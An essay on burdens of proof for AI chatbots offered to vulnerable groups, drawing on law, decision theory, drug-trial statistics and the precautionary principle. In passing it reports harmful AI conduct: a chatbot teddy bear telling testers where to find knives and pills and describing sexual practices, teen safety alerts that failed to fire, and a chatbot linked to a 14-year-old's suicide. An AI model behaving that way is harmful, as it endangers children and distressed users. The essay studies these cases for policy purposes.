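# Who should bear the burden of proof when AI is deployed to vulnerable populations

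## What a burden of proof is, and who counts as vulnerable

A burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence for a claim. Whoever bears it loses if the evidence is missing. The idea comes from law, where it settles lawsuits that the evidence leaves undecided. Regulators also use it when they decide whether a product may go on sale before anyone is sure of its effects. It matters for artificial intelligence because companies now offer AI systems to children, patients, older people and others who are more likely than most to be harmed, often before anyone knows whether the systems help or hurt them.

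A company might offer 14-year-olds a chatbot for emotional support. Young people already use chatbots this way. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults had ever asked one for mental health advice, and that most of those who had asked had told nobody. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower figure in England, 2.7% in the past year, among pupils with a mean age of 14. The English survey listed AI among many possible sources of support, which may explain part of the gap. Of the English users who rated the help they got, 55.9% called it helpful and 12.8% unhelpful.

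A teenager can find a chatbot helpful without being better off for using it, and evidence of actual benefit is thin. The review *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth* describes a week-long study of REALbot, a chatbot for rural LGBTQ+ teenagers aged 14 to 19. The 20 participants liked it, but their isolation and depressive symptoms did not change significantly. A study this small could easily miss a modest benefit or harm. Evidence on safeguards is also thin. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies and found that for most risks, researchers had only proposed a countermeasure. Few had built one, fewer had evaluated one, and the evaluations often measured technical performance instead of protection from harm.

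Even if nobody does anything further, the law already determines whether the 14-year-olds can use the chatbot. If the law requires no approval, the company keeps offering it, and anyone who wants it withdrawn has to provide evidence of harm. If the law requires approval, the chatbot stays off the market until the company provides the evidence needed for approval.

Something close to this happened in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protective settings for accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, published *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* before testing the settings. After testing that ended on 28 September, the organisation rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the company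 could offer them a safe experience. Teenagers had access throughout. Withholding the new settings alone would not have changed that, because they could already use ChatGPT without them. "Waiting for evidence" could therefore have meant withholding the settings or keeping teenagers off ChatGPT altogether.

### The five parts of a burden of proof

Any rule of this kind has five parts, whether or not its drafters spelled them out:

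- Who carries the burden: the company, or the people who object to the product.
- What they must show. "It is safe", "it works" and "it causes harm" are different claims, and each needs a population attached, because a finding about adults may not hold for 14-year-olds.
- How strongly they must show it. Lawyers call this the standard of proof.
- By when: before the product goes on sale, by some date afterwards, or at no fixed time.
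- The default, meaning what happens to the product while the evidence is missing or inconclusive.

The parts work together, so a rule that is strict in one can be undermined by weakness in another. If a law required the chatbot company to prove safety within three years, but let it sell in the meantime and set no consequence for missing the deadline, the company would formally bear the burden but could keep selling without ever proving safety.

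A developer builds the AI system, and a deployer offers it to users or applies it to people. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT, whereas a school that buys a wellbeing chatbot for its pupils is only a deployer. Regulators write detailed rules under powers that legislators give them, judge whether the evidence meets those rules, and may order changes or a withdrawal. They can also decide not to enforce a requirement that legally applies, which is called enforcement discretion. The default in practice then differs from the default in law.

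### Producing evidence and persuading

In law, "burden of proof" covers two duties, which New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* sets out. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence that a reasonable judge or jury could find for that side. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence ends up evenly balanced. The two burdens can fall on different parties. A legal textbook's *§ 4.05 Key Points* gives the example of self-defence, where in some places the accused must first produce some evidence of it and the prosecution must then disprove it. A regulator could similarly ask critics of a chatbot for credible reports of harm, then require the company to persuade it that the product is safe.

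The burden of persuasion can decide a case by itself. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, thought the school placement his Maryland district offered was inadequate, so they paid for a private school and sought reimbursement. The hearing judge first put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court put the burden on the district, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise" (evenly balanced), and ruled for the parents. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents, because the statute did not address the question and the ordinary rule places the burden on the party seeking relief.

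The parents' best argument was that the school held the information. The majority replied that the law already gave parents access to the school's records and a right to an independent evaluation at public expense. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, thought that policy, convenience and fairness could justify a different allocation. The majority also remarked that very few cases end in a tie. That is less reassuring for a new AI product, because usually hardly anyone has gathered evidence about it. The ordinary rule is also hard to apply to AI. One justification for it is that whoever wants to change the status quo should have to make the case. When a chatbot is already on sale, that could describe both the company that introduced it and the regulator that wants to remove it.

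Officials have sometimes favored the weaker side when the evidence was evenly balanced. The US Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule did this for people claiming benefits for black lung disease or maritime work injuries. The US Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) because it conflicted with the Administrative Procedure Act.

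The law must also settle how strong the evidence has to be. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), all sides agreed that the employer had to prove its sales staff were exempt from the overtime law, but they disagreed about how convincing that proof had to be. The staff wanted a demanding standard, partly because employers control much of the evidence and workers may have low incomes. The Court unanimously chose the usual civil standard, under which a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. That standard divides the risk of error roughly equally between the two sides. The Court noted that workers in discrimination cases face the same disadvantages under the same standard. The Constitution requires stronger proof before a state commits someone to a psychiatric hospital or ends a parent's rights, but in those cases the state is taking something from an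 individual. Rulings like *E.M.D. Sales* fill gaps in statutes, so a legislature writing a law on chatbots could choose differently on every point.

### Three standards

Policy on untested products mostly draws on three combinations of the five parts.

| | Precautionary standard | Proof-of-benefit standard | Permissive-until-harm standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries the burden | Developer or deployer | Developer or deployer | Regulator or injured person |
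| What they must show | The product is acceptably safe | The product works, and its benefits outweigh its risks | The product causes harm |
| How strongly | To the level of safety evidence the rule sets | To the level the rule sets for benefit and risk together | In a civil court, usually more likely than not; a regulator's statute may set another level |
| By when | Before sale | Before sale | At any time once sales begin |
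| Default | Withheld | Withheld | Stays on sale |

An emotional-support chatbot that made no difference to its users would pass under the precautionary standard and fail under the proof-of-benefit standard. One that comforted most teenagers but badly upset a few might fail the first and pass the second, depending on how much harm "acceptably safe" allows. Under the permissive-until-harm standard, both would stay on sale until somebody proved harm. The table doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Harm reduction judges a risky product against what its users would otherwise do. It is a way of choosing the comparison, and a regulator could combine it with any of the three standards.

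Experts disagree about which standard fits. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* collects their answers on how to deploy such tools among high-risk groups. Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, wants to restrict use by people with psychotic disorders or at risk of suicide, and to restrict or carefully control use by the young and the old. Hank Greely, a law professor, would decide based on evidence of safety and effectiveness gathered among the vulnerable groups themselves. Holly Dubois worries that limits on access could "throttle desperately needed advancements", and points out that more than half of US counties have no psychiatrist. Daniel Barron would set the rule task by task, with light requirements for a tool that schedules appointments and heavy human supervision for one that diagnoses severe mental illness.

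### Who counts as vulnerable

Kleinman and Dubois also disagree about who counts as vulnerable. Dubois objects to the assumption that anyone with a diagnosis such as bipolar disorder has persistently poor judgment. Research ethicists have argued over the same point for decades. *Personalizing Approaches in International Projects Engaging Individuals with Vulnerabilities* reports that vulnerability has no universally accepted definition, though most accounts center on a greater likelihood of harm or less ability to protect one's own interests.

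The older approach to defining vulnerability lists groups. The Belmont Report, published by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) as *Read the Belmont Report*, was issued in April 1979 by a national commission on research ethics that Congress had created in 1974. It names racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and the institutionalised as people whom researchers may keep seeking out because they are close at hand and easy to manipulate. It also calls for protecting anyone whose capacity for self-determination is immature or impaired, and holds that researchers should turn to adults before children. When a study does involve vulnerable people, the appropriateness of involving them "should itself be demonstrated". The researcher therefore bears the burden of proof before the study starts, and the vulnerable group is excluded unless the researcher meets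 it.

Its reach is limited because the commission defined research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge, and wrote that a procedure does not become research merely by being new. By this definition, a company that releases an untested chatbot to sell it is mostly not doing research. A 14-year-old who uses the chatbot as a customer can therefore lack a protection they would have as a research subject.

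The Argentine bioethicist Florencia Luna objects to fixed lists of vulnerable groups. According to *A queer feminist posthuman framework for bioethics*, she argues that labelling women as vulnerable, for instance, treats vulnerability as part of their nature when particular conditions cause it. Luna prefers to speak of layers of vulnerability, which "may be acquired, as well as removed, one by one" (quoted in *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*). *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* describes a layer as a disposition, meaning a raised risk of harm in a certain context, which a trigger turns into actual harm. Some layers also cascade, setting off or worsening others. A 14-year-old might have layers from immaturity, loneliness and an eating disorder, and a break-up might be the trigger. An adult who belongs to no listed group might have two of the same layers.

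Listing groups as vulnerable can also harm them. *Shared decision making in mental health* describes how the label can stigmatise people with mental illness and lead researchers to leave them out of studies, so that little is known about them. A rule that demands evidence about these people is then hard to satisfy, partly because earlier efforts to protect them limited the research.

But layers are hard to turn into a rule. A research ethics committee can look at one study and its participants, while a chatbot company mostly sees an account and may not reliably know even the user's age. When Common Sense Media registered test accounts as adults and told ChatGPT that the user was 13, the accounts never switched to the teen version. Some critics doubt that vulnerability adds anything to the older concepts of harm and consent. *The concept of ‘vulnerability’ in research ethics* reports this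 objection along with a practical answer, that the word is useful if it makes reviewers notice problems they would otherwise miss.

The philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds sort vulnerability by its source. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* (Jacobs, 2019) applies their scheme to technology. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body, feelings and a need for other people. Situational vulnerability comes from social, economic or other circumstances. Pathogenic vulnerability, a subset of situational vulnerability, can arise when an attempt to help makes people more vulnerable or exposes them in a new way. One person can fall under all three categories.

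Age is one source of inherent vulnerability to AI. Teenagers are still forming a sense of self, and PhillyVoice's *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (2026) warns that they may experience a simulated relationship as real. According to MarketBeat, Common Sense Media's research found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teens to trust a chatbot's advice.

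In the English survey, Okechukwu and colleagues found that two forms of situational vulnerability were associated with using AI for mental health support. After adjustment for other characteristics, frequent food insecurity was associated with 1.87 times the odds of such use, and frequent loneliness with 1.58 times the odds. A survey at one point in time cannot establish cause and effect, but this one suggests that the users of such a chatbot are worse off than teenagers in general, so a study of average teenagers could miss how it affects them.

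Jacobs illustrates pathogenic vulnerability with Miriam, an imagined 88-year-old who uses a smart pill bottle that reminds her to take her medicine and can report to her family. The reminders help her live at home, but the reports might persuade her family to move her to a nursing home against her wishes. She may feel unable to refuse them access because she depends on their care.

ChatGPT's alerts to parents may carry a similar risk. Common Sense Media linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and had testers disclose suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in explicit terms for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, though some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. Common Sense Media is concerned that a parent who counts on an alert may watch less closely than one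 who never had the feature. The test did not measure whether parents do this. If they do, a company that cites its safeguards as evidence of safety would need to show how families behave once the safeguards are in place, as well as whether the alerts arrive.

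## How the costs of two mistakes set the evidence required

A regulator deciding whether a company may offer a support chatbot to 14-year-olds could mistakenly approve one that does more harm than good, or refuse one that would have done more good than harm. With a given body of evidence, the regulator can make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common. How sure it should be before approving the chatbot therefore depends on how serious each mistake would be.

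### The release threshold

Suppose the chatbot is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. Let p be the probability that it is beneficial. If it is, the average user gains an amount B. If it is harmful, the average user loses H. Withholding the chatbot leaves everyone as they were, which counts as zero. The expected value of release, meaning the average outcome weighted by probability, is then

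pB − (1 − p)H

for each user. Release is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

p > H / (B + H)

The right-hand side is the release threshold. H is the cost of a mistaken release, and B is the cost of a mistaken refusal, which is what users miss out on.

Here is an example with invented numbers. For adults, let B = 1 and H = 1, so the threshold is 0.5. For teenagers, let B = 1 but suppose a harmful chatbot would do them four times as much damage, so H = 4 and the threshold is 0.8. Suppose the evidence puts p at 0.7 for both groups. The expected value of release per user is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for adults and 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 for teenagers. The regulator should allow the chatbot for adults and withhold it from teenagers, even though the evidence about the two groups is equally good.

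Only the ratio of H to B affects the threshold. If teenagers stood to gain four times as much as adults, as well as to lose four times as much, their threshold would return to 0.5. High stakes therefore justify a stricter rule only when the potential loss is large relative to the potential gain. The number of users doesn't affect the threshold either, because it multiplies H and B equally, though a larger number makes it more worthwhile to study the product first. The formula also assumes the decision is final. If the regulator can withdraw the chatbot later and people can recover from the harm, the formula needs a second period.

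### Why "more likely than not" is usually the wrong bar

In *Burden of Proof*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (2012) complained that lawyers have hardly ever justified the strength of evidence they demand. Kaplow suspects that a 50% threshold appeals to them mainly because 0% and 100% are the only other numbers that stand out. By contrast, doctors deciding whether to operate consider what the surgery does to people who have the disease and to people who don't, as well as whether the patient is more likely than not to have it.

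Kaplow uses the same reasoning as the release threshold to analyse licences, planning permission and other decisions about future conduct. The analysis weighs how many applicants are harmful and how many benign, how likely each kind is to produce the evidence in front of the regulator, and how much is at stake with each. The more-likely-than-not rule considers only the first two, so it minimises the total loss from mistakes only if the two mistakes are equally bad. In the example, they are equally bad for adults but not for teenagers. Kaplow illustrates the point with a driving test, where the examiner should be much surer that an applicant is safe before licensing them to carry hazardous substances than before issuing an ordinary licence.

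The share of applicants' products that are beneficial can affect the evidence required as much as the stakes do. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds that a product is beneficial after a study equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times as likely the result is from a beneficial product as from a harmful one. Suppose half of all support chatbots would benefit teenagers, so the odds start at 1 to 1. A threshold of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the company needs a study result four times as likely from a beneficial chatbot as from a harmful one. If only one in five would benefit them, the odds start at 1 to 4, and the company needs a result 16 times as likely to meet the same threshold.

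In Kaplow's model of future conduct, it makes no difference whether the law allows or forbids an activity by default. Allowing the teenage chatbot when the chance of net benefit is above 80% is the same rule as forbidding it when the chance of net harm is above 20%. Under this rule, even a regulator that allowed the chatbot by default would ban it if the chance of net harm were 25%. In practice, the burden of proof matters more, because the law often sets different thresholds for the two sides and because the default stays in place when nobody has gathered evidence.

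Kaplow adds that approval rules change what companies do beforehand. A stricter threshold discourages investment in good products as well as bad ones, and the best threshold has to allow for both effects. Lawsuits over past harm differ because the law there mainly aims to influence what people do before anyone sues. A parent's claim for damages against a chatbot company might therefore call for a different standard of proof than a decision to license the same chatbot.

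### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science had argued over a similar idea since the late 1940s. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that because no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. He held that this decision depends on "how serious a mistake would be". For example, we would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we can accept less certainty that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

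Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The same evidence could be good enough for a veterinarian inoculating pet monkeys but too weak for a doctor inoculating children. A scientist who declared the batch "safe" or "unsafe" would make the wrong choice for one of them. The chatbot example has the same structure, with one value of p and two groups of users.

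Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.7 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, which also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded that this was one of the most serious objections to this view of science.

Heather Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists risk error when they choose a method, classify data and interpret results, well before anyone reports a probability. In a toxicology study, for example, researchers compare cancer rates in animals that did and did not receive a chemical, and they must choose how large a difference counts as a real effect. A stricter criterion produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers, and reducing both errors requires a better experiment, such as one with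 more animals. Douglas studied research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, and according to MSUToday kept finding scientists who justified such choices by their worries about over-regulation or under-regulation.

Research on chatbots requires similar choices. If a quarter of the teenagers in a trial stop using the chatbot, the researchers might assume that they recovered, that they got worse, or that they were much like those who stayed. Each assumption can yield a different p. A company that would lose revenue from a refusal has a reason to choose the assumption most favorable to its chatbot, and a regulator that received only p would not know which one was used. Katie Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* also defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that they cannot avoid such judgments in practice.

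Jeffrey's division of labour still seems right for the final decision, since the people who study a chatbot have no special authority over how much harm to teenagers is worth accepting. But Douglas's point means regulators can't treat p as a neutral input. They would need to see how much it changes when researchers make other defensible choices.

### Calculating error rates for drug trials

Trials for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conventionally limit the false-positive rate, the chance that a drug with no effect passes, to 2.5%, whether the drug treats a fatal cancer or a mild complaint. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the rate that would minimise the expected cost of both mistakes, approving an ineffective drug and rejecting an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, this rate was 23.9% to 27.8%, around ten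 times the conventional figure. For prostate cancer, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the conventional rate was too lax.

An earlier working paper with the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method. A drug either works, by a fixed and modest amount, or does nothing and has side effects, with a 50% chance of each. The cost of approving a useless drug is 0.07 per patient, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. That figure comes from American data on the adverse effects of medical treatment, and it is the same for every disease. The cost of refusing a drug that works is the severity of the disease, which the authors estimated from the deaths and disability it causes among the people who have it. They also counted the costs of the trial itself, to participants who take a useless drug and to all the patients who wait while it runs. They then looked for the trial size and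 pass mark with the lowest total expected cost. These are some of their 25 results:

| Disease | Severity (0 to 1) | Best false-positive rate | Patients in each arm of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

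For these five diseases, the best trial also gets smaller as the disease gets more severe, because delay costs patients more.

The false-positive rate is how often useless drugs pass, while p is the probability that a particular drug works given its results. The release threshold is the lowest p at which a drug is approved, so it helps determine the false-positive rate. With H = 0.07 and B = 0.71, the threshold for a pancreatic cancer drug is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or about 9%. With B = 0.05, the threshold for a prostate cancer drug is about 58%. Under this model, regulators would approve a pancreatic cancer drug with just over a 9% chance of working, because patients would lose little by trying it compared with what they would lose if regulators refused one that worked.

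These numbers depend on some rough assumptions. The model counts the full severity of the disease as the harm from a mistaken refusal, even though it assumes the drug helps only modestly. This probably exaggerates B and makes the best error rate for severe diseases too high. The model also assumes the same side effects for every disease, which Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge is crude, and some cancer drugs are much more toxic than the average treatment. The direction of the result is more convincing than the exact percentages. Severe illness lowers the evidence required in the drug model by raising B, whereas youth increased it in the chatbot example by raising H. Both B and H might be higher for a very distressed teenager with no other source of help.

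The FDA has moved some way towards this approach. Its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) keeps 2.5% as the usual limit for conventional trials. For Bayesian trials, it lets companies propose other criteria for success, including ones that minimise the expected loss from approving an ineffective drug or refusing an effective one.

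### When people disagree about B and H

People will not agree on how many evenings of comfort make up for one hospital admission. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that patients dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about an experimental drug's side effects than a company whose shareholders would pay for wrongful-death lawsuits. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the FDA gives far too much weight to the harm from approving a drug compared with the harm from refusing one, partly because it wants to avoid blame. The prostate cancer result complicates this criticism, because the conventional error rate was not cautious enough in that case.

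The disagreement may matter less than it seems. Release is worthwhile if H is less than p/(1 − p) times B. At p = 0.7, that multiple is about 2.3, so someone who thinks a harmful chatbot would hurt teenagers three times as much as a good one would help them should withhold it, and so should someone who thinks it would hurt them ten times as much. They only need to settle their difference if one of their estimates is below 2.3 and the other is above it. The formula can't show which estimate is right, so they would have to resolve that some other way.

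Regulators who refuse to put numbers on B and H still assume a ratio between them. A rule that withholds a product until regulators are 95% sure it is beneficial makes sense only if H is 19 times B. Similarly, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated when conventional drug trials, with a 2.5% false-positive rate and an 85% to 95% chance of detecting a drug that works, would be the best choice. They would be best for a disease with a severity of only 0.02 to 0.04 and roughly 15,000 to 25,000 patients. Few people would knowingly pick those values for a deadly cancer. Rudner argued more generally that scientists who make value decisions unconsciously leave part of their method "scientifically out of control".

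Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that an advisory board of patient representatives, perhaps joined by carers, doctors and others, could estimate the costs of the two mistakes, while FDA officials would still make the final decision. A regulator of chatbots could ask teenagers, parents and clinicians for similar estimates. Their answers might differ widely, but the regulator would have to explain which ones it used.

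### When some users gain and others lose

B and H are averages, so they may not show how benefits and harms are divided among users. Suppose a chatbot helps 95 out of 100 teenagers by 1 unit each and harms the other five by 10 units each. The total is 95 − 50 = 45, so the chatbot is beneficial on average, although the five who are harmed get nothing in return. Under the formula, it should be released even if everyone knows these numbers for certain.

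One defence is that each teenager faces the same gamble beforehand and can expect to gain 0.45. This works only if nobody can tell who the five will be. If they are mostly teenagers with eating disorders, those teenagers face a much worse gamble than everyone else. Under Kaplow's analysis, the regulator would treat each group it can recognise as a separate class with its own threshold. The company could then withhold the chatbot from teenagers with eating disorders and offer it to the rest. But researchers might know that this group bears the harm while the company cannot tell which of its users belong to it.

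A regulator could then give extra weight to harm. In this example, counting each unit of harm as more than 1.9 units would reverse the decision. Alternatively, the regulator could cap the rate of serious harm regardless of the average benefit. This is closer to a precautionary standard and means no longer maximising expected value. The choice between extra weight and a cap is moral. If the five teenagers risk lasting injury and the other 95 get mild comfort, a cap seems easier to defend to the people who would be hurt.

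The company's profits raise the same problem, because Kaplow's model includes the private benefit to whoever wants permission to act. Counting profits in B would lower the threshold and let the company's gains offset harm to teenagers. A regulator whose job is to protect those teenagers could reasonably leave profits out, but it would still have to consider whether companies would build useful products under the stricter rule.

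### Where p comes from

For an established class of drugs, regulators can look at how often similar drugs have worked. A new kind of chatbot may have no such record, and a small study will not make up for that lack. The 20-person REALbot study, for instance, would barely change p, so p would depend mostly on the prior, the probability someone assigned before seeing the study.

The evidence required can depend heavily on the prior. When Montazerhodjat and Lo raised the prior chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60%, the best false-positive rate rose from 27.9% to 51.2%, so a useless drug would pass more often than it failed. If companies chose their own priors, they could get weak products approved by choosing optimistic ones.

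Kaplow thinks regulators should use priors anyway. A regulator who ignores how often similar products turn out to be harmful makes the same error as a doctor who reads a test result without considering how common the disease is. To limit manipulation, the FDA's draft guidance advises companies to fix and justify the prior before the trial, and to check how much the conclusions depend on it. It also suggests that a sceptical prior might suit a drug when several closely related ones have failed. Montazerhodjat and Lo would have the FDA itself form the priors, because it sees confidential results from across the industry. A regulator of chatbots could do this only if developers had to show it their results, including the disappointing ones.

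Sometimes the exact value of p doesn't matter. If one expert estimates p at 0.55 and another at 0.75, the hypothetical chatbot passes for adults and fails for teenagers on both estimates. But if their estimates are 0.7 and 0.9, the decision about teenagers depends on which expert is right, so the regulator has a good reason to ask for more evidence.

Some statisticians would avoid priors altogether. Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which picks the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. In the example, a mistaken release to teenagers has a loss of 4 and a mistaken refusal has a loss of 1, so with no study results the rule requires withholding the chatbot, without an estimate of p. But the same rule would require releasing a drug for a fatal disease whenever B was larger than H, however unlikely the drug was to work. Jeffrey considered minimax too pessimistic as a general policy,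 though sensible in some conditions, and admitted that nobody had worked out what those conditions were.

A regulator that is unsure of p may also have more than two options. It can allow a product for a limited group first, whereas a skater testing thin ice, as Jeffrey observed, cannot arrange to fall in only part way. Charles Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, used decision theory to analyze the FDA's yes-or-no choice, with partial approval as the alternative. For the teenage chatbot, p = 0.7 would still be too low to justify even a small release on the users' expected benefit alone. The case for one would have to rest on what the regulator could learn from it and on protecting the teenagers who took part.

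## Withholding a product until it is shown to be safe

A regulator may have almost no basis for estimating p, the probability that a new kind of chatbot is beneficial. Under a precautionary standard, it can still keep the chatbot off the market until the company shows the product is acceptably safe. People who favor such rules often appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy and has many versions. Two of the best-known versions have quite different requirements.

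### The weak and strong versions

Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is usually called the weak version of the precautionary principle because it doesn't assign anyone the burden of proof or require any particular measure. A government could follow it and still let farmers use a suspect pesticide, as long as it paid for research and required a warning label.

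A group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists wrote the Wingspread Statement at a meeting in Wisconsin in January 1998. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if the threat isn't serious and nobody has fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". This is the basis of the strong version of the precautionary principle, under which the proponent must prove that an activity is safe before going ahead.

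The Wingspread Statement specifies only one of the five parts of a burden of proof, who carries it. It leaves open what the proponent must show, how strong the proof must be, when it is due, and what happens in the meantime. For the chatbot that offers emotional support to 14-year-olds, the weak version means a state can't refuse to act merely because no one has run a long trial. The strong version means the company must keep 14-year-olds off the chatbot until it has proved the chatbot safe, but "safe" could mean anything from "no deaths" to "no worse than a diary".

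### Does the strong version forbid everything?

In a 2003 article, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepted the weak version but argued that the strong one gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs, but some patients die waiting for good ones. If a possible harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both selling a new drug and delaying it.

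Requiring proof of safety can count both against offering a chatbot and against withdrawing it. The chatbot might encourage a 14-year-old to self-harm, so the company has to prove that it won't. But another 14-year-old may have confided only in the chatbot, so the regulator would have to prove that taking it away is safe, and neither the company nor the regulator has the evidence.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. Vivid harms come to mind easily, and people dislike losing what they have more than missing a gain. News outlets report a death linked to a chatbot, but usually not a teenager calling a helpline because a chatbot suggested it.

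The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006, in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, by limiting when the principle applies. He took three conditions from John Rawls, who had used them to say when it makes sense to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, a rule close to minimax. The decision-maker must have no reliable probabilities, must care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and must face other options with outcomes that nobody could accept. Gardiner adds that these outcomes must be realistic, so a far-fetched story about a product isn't enough to ban it.

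With these limits, the principle no longer forbids everything, but it also applies much less often. Most disputes over chatbots will be about whether the second condition is met. A parent who thinks a chatbot adds nothing to a child's life will say it is, and a teacher whose pupils practise French with one will say it isn't.

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) relies on proportionality instead. Steel holds that anyone applying the precautionary principle must specify how bad the harm is, how strong the evidence for it must be, and which precaution to take. The precaution must then pass tests of consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify the precaution not also forbid it. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly precaution among those that pass the consistency test.

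Suppose a state adopts the rule "if there is credible evidence that a policy could lead to teenage suicides, prevent it". Lawsuits describing such deaths might count as credible evidence against leaving chatbots unrestricted. The state must then ask whether there is equally credible evidence that a ban would lead to suicides. If there is, the rule forbids the ban too, and the state needs another measure, such as requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. If there is only speculation, the ban is consistent with the rule, but the state should still prefer the crisis-line requirement if it would prevent the deaths with fewer drawbacks.

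This answers Sunstein's objection, provided the regulator applies the same standard of evidence to the harms of acting and of not acting. It also means that anyone applying the strong version has to examine the particular product and the particular restriction.

### California's moratorium on chatbot toys

Toys are a relatively easy case. On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a ban on toys that contain companion chatbots. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), prohibits anyone from making or selling such a toy, or offering one to a retailer. It defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The ban lapses on 1 January 2031.

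The main evidence came from tests by the U.S. Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation. *SB 867 (Padilla)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) recounts that PIRG tested four chatbot toys in 2025. Three ran on some version of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use, yet companies market some chatbot toys for children as young as three. The worst, a teddy bear called Kumma made by FoloToy, told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, and explained how to light a match. When a researcher raised the subject of kink, it described several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore.

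These tests show that a toy on sale could produce such replies, but not how often a child would hear them, since the testers were adults looking for failures and Kumma's safeguards were less consistent than those of the other three. Much of the remaining evidence concerned older children and different products. The bill's author cited Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after months of romantic and sexual conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California cited surveys of young people's use of AI companions and studies linking heavy use to loneliness and dependence. The committee did not describe any study that followed children who owned a chatbot toy.

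The case for the ban therefore rests on precaution. Children Now, the bill's sponsor, called it "a precautionary approach". The ban meets Gardiner's conditions fairly well. Nobody has reliable probabilities for how years of talking to an affectionate machine affect a four-year-old. The child gives up little, because ordinary teddy bears remain on sale. It is more debatable whether the worst realistic outcome is unacceptable, but a young child who follows instructions for lighting a match could start a fire.

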